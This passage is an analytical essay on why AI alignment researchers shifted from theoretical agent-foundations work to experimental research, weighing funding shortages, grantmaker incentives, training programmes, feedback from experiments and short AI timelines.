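*The Field of AI Alignment* also suggests a psychological cause. In its example, a third newcomer, Carol, glimpses the hardest part of a problem, sees no starting point within a few seconds, and turns back to something easier, which she justifies afterwards. In the discussion, one commenter doubted that this happens, arguing that the field rewards people who point out new difficulties. Another was sure that it does, and said that five years earlier researchers had openly admitted that the real problems were too hard and that "I must eat and have friends", so they would look for funding for something vaguely related to AI and safety.

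If that memory is accurate, the need for income and company was already influencing people's choice of topics around 2019, about three years before FTX collapsed, so the funding squeeze may have worsened that pressure but didn't create it.

Two later reviews of *The Field of AI Alignment* disagreed about how much of this was a fault. One reviewer thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for solvable problems, and that he was mostly complaining about other researchers' taste. The other found the account of Carol insightful, but thought people could also do great alignment work by following their curiosity. A commenter in the original discussion wrote that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones. A theorist who refuses to compromise may therefore spend years on an irrelevant problem or a hopeless approach.

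Wentworth's account of recruitment is less convincing. He blamed effective altruist student clubs for supplying the field with fairly typical science undergraduates, who in his view lack the technical knowledge to see a way into the core problems. A commenter writing from the perspective of MATS, a training programme, replied that only about 20 per cent of participants in its last four or so rounds were undergraduates, and that about half of those it accepted were working professionals. Wentworth proposed recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and letting them form a mostly separate community, which would favour research like his own.

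Theorists who don't need anyone's money or approval are the best test of whether incentives drew researchers to experiments. If these theorists had taken up experiments as readily as people on short grants, that would be strong evidence against the incentive explanation. Steven Byrnes, who has steady institute funding, didn't take up experiments, but he is only one person.

### The median researcher

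Wentworth had made a related argument in July 2023, in the same online discussion where he reported that grantmakers were short of money. When someone suggested that governments could pay for alignment research, he answered that he would prefer no funding at all.

His reason was that the typical researcher, not the best one, determines which ideas spread through a technical field. He gave the example of psychology, where the best researchers knew enough statistics to recognise a worthless study but the median researcher didn't, so weak findings became famous. If a government put $100 billion into alignment, he expected people with nominally relevant projects to make up more than 90 per cent of the field. Work that met their standards would then win attention and, later, grants.

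If Wentworth is right that rapid growth lowers a field's standards, researchers should drift towards easy problems fastest when money is plentiful, and a shortage should slow them down. AI safety funding grew most in 2025 and 2026, well after the LTFF's worst months. A drift that happened mainly in those years would fit his argument better than the idea that researchers gave up theory because they were short of money.

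One commenter on *The Median Researcher Problem*, a discussion of the same idea, thought the median lab leader mattered more than the median researcher. A leader who discourages bad practices can run a good lab in a bad field. Independent researchers have no lab leader, so the nearest equivalent may be a mentor or a grantmaker. In the 2023 discussion, another reader pointed out that machine learning still makes good progress despite being a huge field with a lot of public money. This may be because experiments give quick feedback and leading conferences reject about three-quarters of submissions.

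### Did experiments provide feedback that theory lacked?

Some researchers think the field moved towards experiments because of what it learned. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" and said the community's biggest mistake was waiting too long to leave it. Early arguments about AI risk relied on analogies, especially with evolution, and on simplifying assumptions such as unlimited computing power. The commenter wrote that when neural networks began to succeed in the mid-2010s, it became apparent that many of those analogies and assumptions didn't apply to them.

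*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes a similar argument from the history of deep learning, where nearly all progress has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition. Its author expected people to align AI systems the same way, and so was sceptical of a mathematical programme led by Paul Christiano, despite respecting his earlier work. Another reader quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who wrote in 2017 that engineers usually build things before anyone has a theory of them. The telescope came before the theory of optics, and the steam engine before thermodynamics.

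Most of these statements describe where the field should go, and few explain how the speaker's own agenda changed. The researcher Adam Shai came closest, in a comment addressed partly to himself. He disagreed with many aspects of mainstream alignment research, but thought critics like him had a duty to show that their ideas work in an experiment or a concrete model, both to persuade others and to avoid fooling themselves with beautiful philosophy. Alexander Turner's move from proofs to experiments is consistent with this reasoning, but it doesn't show why he made the change.

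Theorists have a good reply. Wentworth argued in 2023 that feedback is worst for the problems that might kill people, because developers need little research to fix a danger they can see coming. A field that chooses problems with good feedback will therefore neglect the most dangerous failures. Another defender of theory asked the critic of agent foundations for "grounded" predictions about superintelligence, and expected that anyone who tried would soon fall back on the old analogies. Alignment theorists who assume unlimited computing power are also using a standard idealisation from mathematics and computer science.

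Leo Gao, another researcher, compared the theorists with earlier critics of neural networks, who said for years that larger language models were making no progress towards real understanding. Gao thought the critics' position had become increasingly hard to defend, and that some prosaic work, mainly interpretability, might turn out to matter in the same way. Wentworth basically agreed about interpretability, but didn't usually count it as prosaic alignment. The two were therefore closer than the title of Wentworth's postmortem suggests, and a good part of the experimental work in the surveys falls outside Wentworth's complaint.

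Evidence from language models can also support theory. One reader who was usually critical of agent foundations wanted funding for Wentworth's natural abstraction research because experiments suggested that different networks represent the world in similar ways. Another replied that advanced AI systems were still very unlikely to rely on these shared concepts enough for people to redirect the systems' goals. A participant in a related discussion argued that prosaic research was valuable but far less neglected than theory, so an additional researcher would now achieve less in prosaic research.

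Theorists who stayed with theory after seeing the new models don't refute the idea that researchers were following the evidence. Researchers who switched to experiments while still believing that theory mattered more would count much more strongly against it, and the people who said they had to eat appear to be examples.

### What can a busy grantmaker recognise?

A commenter in the July 2023 discussion claimed that AI safety grantmakers mostly judged applications by superficial markers and seldom examined the technical details closely. The commenter based this on their own observations and conversations with funders. If the claim is true, it probably favors experimenters, who can soon show a paper or a working tool, over theorists, who may have nothing a non-specialist can judge for years.

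A commenter called aysja thought that work in a field without settled methods required an unusual willingness to remain confused, and that Darwin and Einstein both went for years without publishable results on their main question. Someone who replied agreed, and added that if good work is hard to evaluate for years, grantmakers struggle to decide whom to support and to persuade donors to fund it.

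Funders can also have strong preferences. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving.) Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, joked in 2024 that students needed advisers, funders needed grant recipients, and there was free pizza. In these accounts, funders choose experiments because of their own preferences or those of people they trust, rather than because they lack time to understand anything else.

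The LTFF is the best counterexample to both charges. Its managers supported Turner's research although they doubted the direction, and paid Vanessa Kosoy for mathematics that they couldn't assess. But they relied on references and past work, which are markers too. The legibility argument is therefore more convincing as an account of which people get money than of which methods do. Theorists face the same difficulty when choosing other theorists. Alex Altair told Transformer that when he recruited for his group Dovetail, he found it much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet.

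Wentworth seems to have become more pessimistic about funders. In 2023 he said that alignment funders had generally understood the problem well enough to aim at useful work, and that this made them far better than governments. In the story of Alice and Bob, however, funders reward whoever has something to show.

A grantmaker could test the legibility argument by comparing theorists and experimenters who were new to the field, had no publications or well-known referees, and made similar requests. If the theorists won grants as often as the experimenters, a lack of visible results wouldn't explain the field's direction.

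### Mentors, courses and short grants

Newcomers may never get to choose between theory and experiments, because most of the available training leads to experiments. BlueDot, which runs a widely used introductory course in AI safety, had dropped its agent foundations module, according to a commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*. Three-fifths of the articles in its short course on why alignment is difficult were about adjusting models with human or AI feedback. The commenter had written an alternative course on agent foundations but knew of no widely recognised replacement.

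A physics PhD student in the same discussion had the background Wentworth wanted to recruit. The student was willing to work for little pay as a theorist's assistant, but their only lead was MATS, which they feared would steer them towards streetlight research. One person recommended PIBBSS, an interdisciplinary fellowship. Others thought MATS was worth doing even if the project turned out useless, because the student would meet people to argue with and could choose differently afterwards.

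A critic named Tsvi disagreed. He thought MATS would use up the student's energy and surround them with people worrying about extensions, LTFF applications and which popular experiment to run. He would have preferred to give the student $30,000 a year to think about the problem from scratch. A defender of MATS valued its mentors more highly, but agreed that participants shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early. The defender wanted some participants to have one or two years of funding without a six-month deadline.

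The most direct testimony about money came from a researcher replying to someone else's account of burnout. The researcher thought one good paper helped in getting the next opportunity, but that almost all junior researchers had an incentive to keep producing papers for longer than was sensible. They had given up this "paper grind" over the previous six months and were much happier, and would have given it up sooner without short-term grants that required visible progress. They recommended that people with stable funding, such as PhD students, spend more time learning first. This is good evidence that short grants influenced how one person worked, but weaker evidence that funding influenced which topics people chose, because theorists can rush out papers too.

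One participant in the 2023 discussion thought secure jobs mattered more than almost anything else. They pointed to France, which has many more publicly funded, effectively permanent academic posts for its size than most countries, and by their count had won 13 of 66 Fields medals in mathematics, compared with 15 for the United States. Another reader objected that mathematicians can check whether a proof is valid. An alignment researcher can also write a valid proof, but it may have nothing to do with real AI systems, and the researcher might not discover the mistake even with twenty years of job security.

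### Was independence a substitute for missing organisations?

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn argued that alignment researchers became independent largely because there were too few organisations to employ them. He had just founded Apollo Research and said this made him biased. He guessed, from his own hiring and the rejections he had seen elsewhere, that 2 to 20 times as many people could contribute as there were places. The lower figure included only people who could contribute within a month of starting a job, and the higher figure also included people who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor.

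He called independent research a temporary solution for a few people. Hardly anyone with a family or an established career would take the risk, many people preferred working in a team, and the LTFF had little money. He wanted funders to offer groups of up to five people between $100,000 and $300,000 each for a year to cover salaries, computing and an office.

Some people had told Hobbhahn that the field lacked good research agendas, not organisations. He replied that people learn to lead research by trying, and that a new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work. Such a group would naturally start with work that was already popular. But his proposal also allowed for theory. One of the two projects he would have given at least $500,000 was on singular learning theory, the mathematics that Timaeus later applied to real networks.

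The number of organisations has grown since then, with Timaeus, Dovetail and Geoffrey Irving's Resolution among the newer ones. The number of full-time technical researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. Applications to MATS grew much faster. Transformer reported that they had risen about twentyfold in three years, which made the programme nearly as hard to enter as Harvard. Many applicants wouldn't be ready for a research job, so comparing the two figures gives only a rough measure of the shortage. But EA Funds was still making Hobbhahn's complaint when it announced the LTFF's successor in August 2026.

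If Hobbhahn was right, many independents were waiting for a job and had good reason to learn what employers wanted. That explanation would fail if most of them turned down suitable jobs, or if those who wanted jobs chose the same topics as those who didn't. Thomas Larsen expected Joseph Bloom to look for work as an engineer, which supports Hobbhahn's view. Altair, who built his own small theory group, is harder to describe as waiting for an employer.

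### How much time is left?

A theorist who expects powerful AI within a few years may doubt that a new mathematical theory could arrive in time. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expected human-level AI to take off within two years might feel they ought to be acting instead of writing. He was describing other people's attitude to explain why some safety researchers don't publish academic papers, but the same impatience could also put researchers off theory. Hilton's own career doesn't fit a simple move from theory to experiments, since he studied reinforcement learning at OpenAI until 2023 and now leads the organisation that Christiano founded.

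Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, accepts the premise more fully. He wrote in response to the postmortem that in many possible futures theory came too late or never delivered, while prosaic ideas succeeded. He still thought theory was neglected and potentially crucial, and he defended both kinds of research.

In the discussion that followed, a critic of mainstream alignment research drew the opposite conclusion. The critic said that trying to understand minds before deciding what to build was a bad way to do science in ordinary times, but seemed more hopeful when there was a "cruel deadline" and the problem required ideas nobody had yet had. In the critic's view, being quick wouldn't make experiments useful if they failed to address the central difficulties.

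Short timelines can also count against experimental work. Wentworth told Gao that interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. In 2023, Hobbhahn was planning for transformative AI by 2033 or earlier, but he wanted the field to expand quickly in the first few years, partly so that researchers could start projects that would take a long time to produce results.

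Kosoy offered a related explanation based more on pessimism than on dates. MIRI had created and promoted the agent foundations agenda, so when it essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that all such approaches were doomed. MIRI's extreme pessimism also discouraged anyone who thought it might be right. Kosoy considered this a mistake because she believed MIRI had made real progress but had engaged too little with earlier research and organised itself badly. Her explanation could apply equally to researchers with and without salaries.

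A survey could test the timelines explanation by asking researchers what they worked on and when they expected powerful AI. If theorists expected it as soon as experimenters did, short timelines alone couldn't explain why they chose different work. Wentworth's remark about interpretability suggests that at least one prominent theorist expects powerful AI soon.

### Explanations that predict the same choices

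Researchers would behave the same way under several of these explanations. The table compares a theorist whose stipend is about to end with one who has a secure income.

| Explanation | Stipend about to end | Secure income |
|---|---|---|
| The field rewards easy problems | Switches or leaves | Feels less pressure, but may still want approval |
| Grantmakers judge by visible results | Switches or leaves, unless already well known | Stays |
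| Training and jobs are mostly experimental | Switches or leaves | Stays |
| Experiments give better feedback | Switches if convinced | Switches if convinced |
| Powerful AI will arrive soon | Switches if theory seems too slow | Switches if theory seems too slow |

The first three explanations all predict that theorists on short stipends will switch or leave more often. A grant list or a survey of the field can't separate them, because Bob's visible results please his funder, impress his mentor and improve his chances of a job at the same time. The last two are just as hard to separate, because each new language model gives experimenters something better to study and may also convince people that they have less time.

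Looking at theorists with secure incomes could help distinguish the first three explanations from the last two, but few such cases are known, and many of those theorists chose theory before ChatGPT existed. Kosoy's explanation complicates the comparison further, because a securely funded theorist who lost heart after MIRI gave up would look, from outside, the same as one who had changed their mind because of language models.

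Asking researchers for their reasons would help, though their answers would need some caution. If Wentworth is right about Carol, she will sincerely say that easier problems are useful steps, whether she came to believe it by weighing the evidence or after turning away from the hard part. Reasons that people give against their own interest are more informative. The researcher who blamed short grants for the paper grind was admitting to having worked in a way they no longer thought sensible, and had little to gain by making that up.
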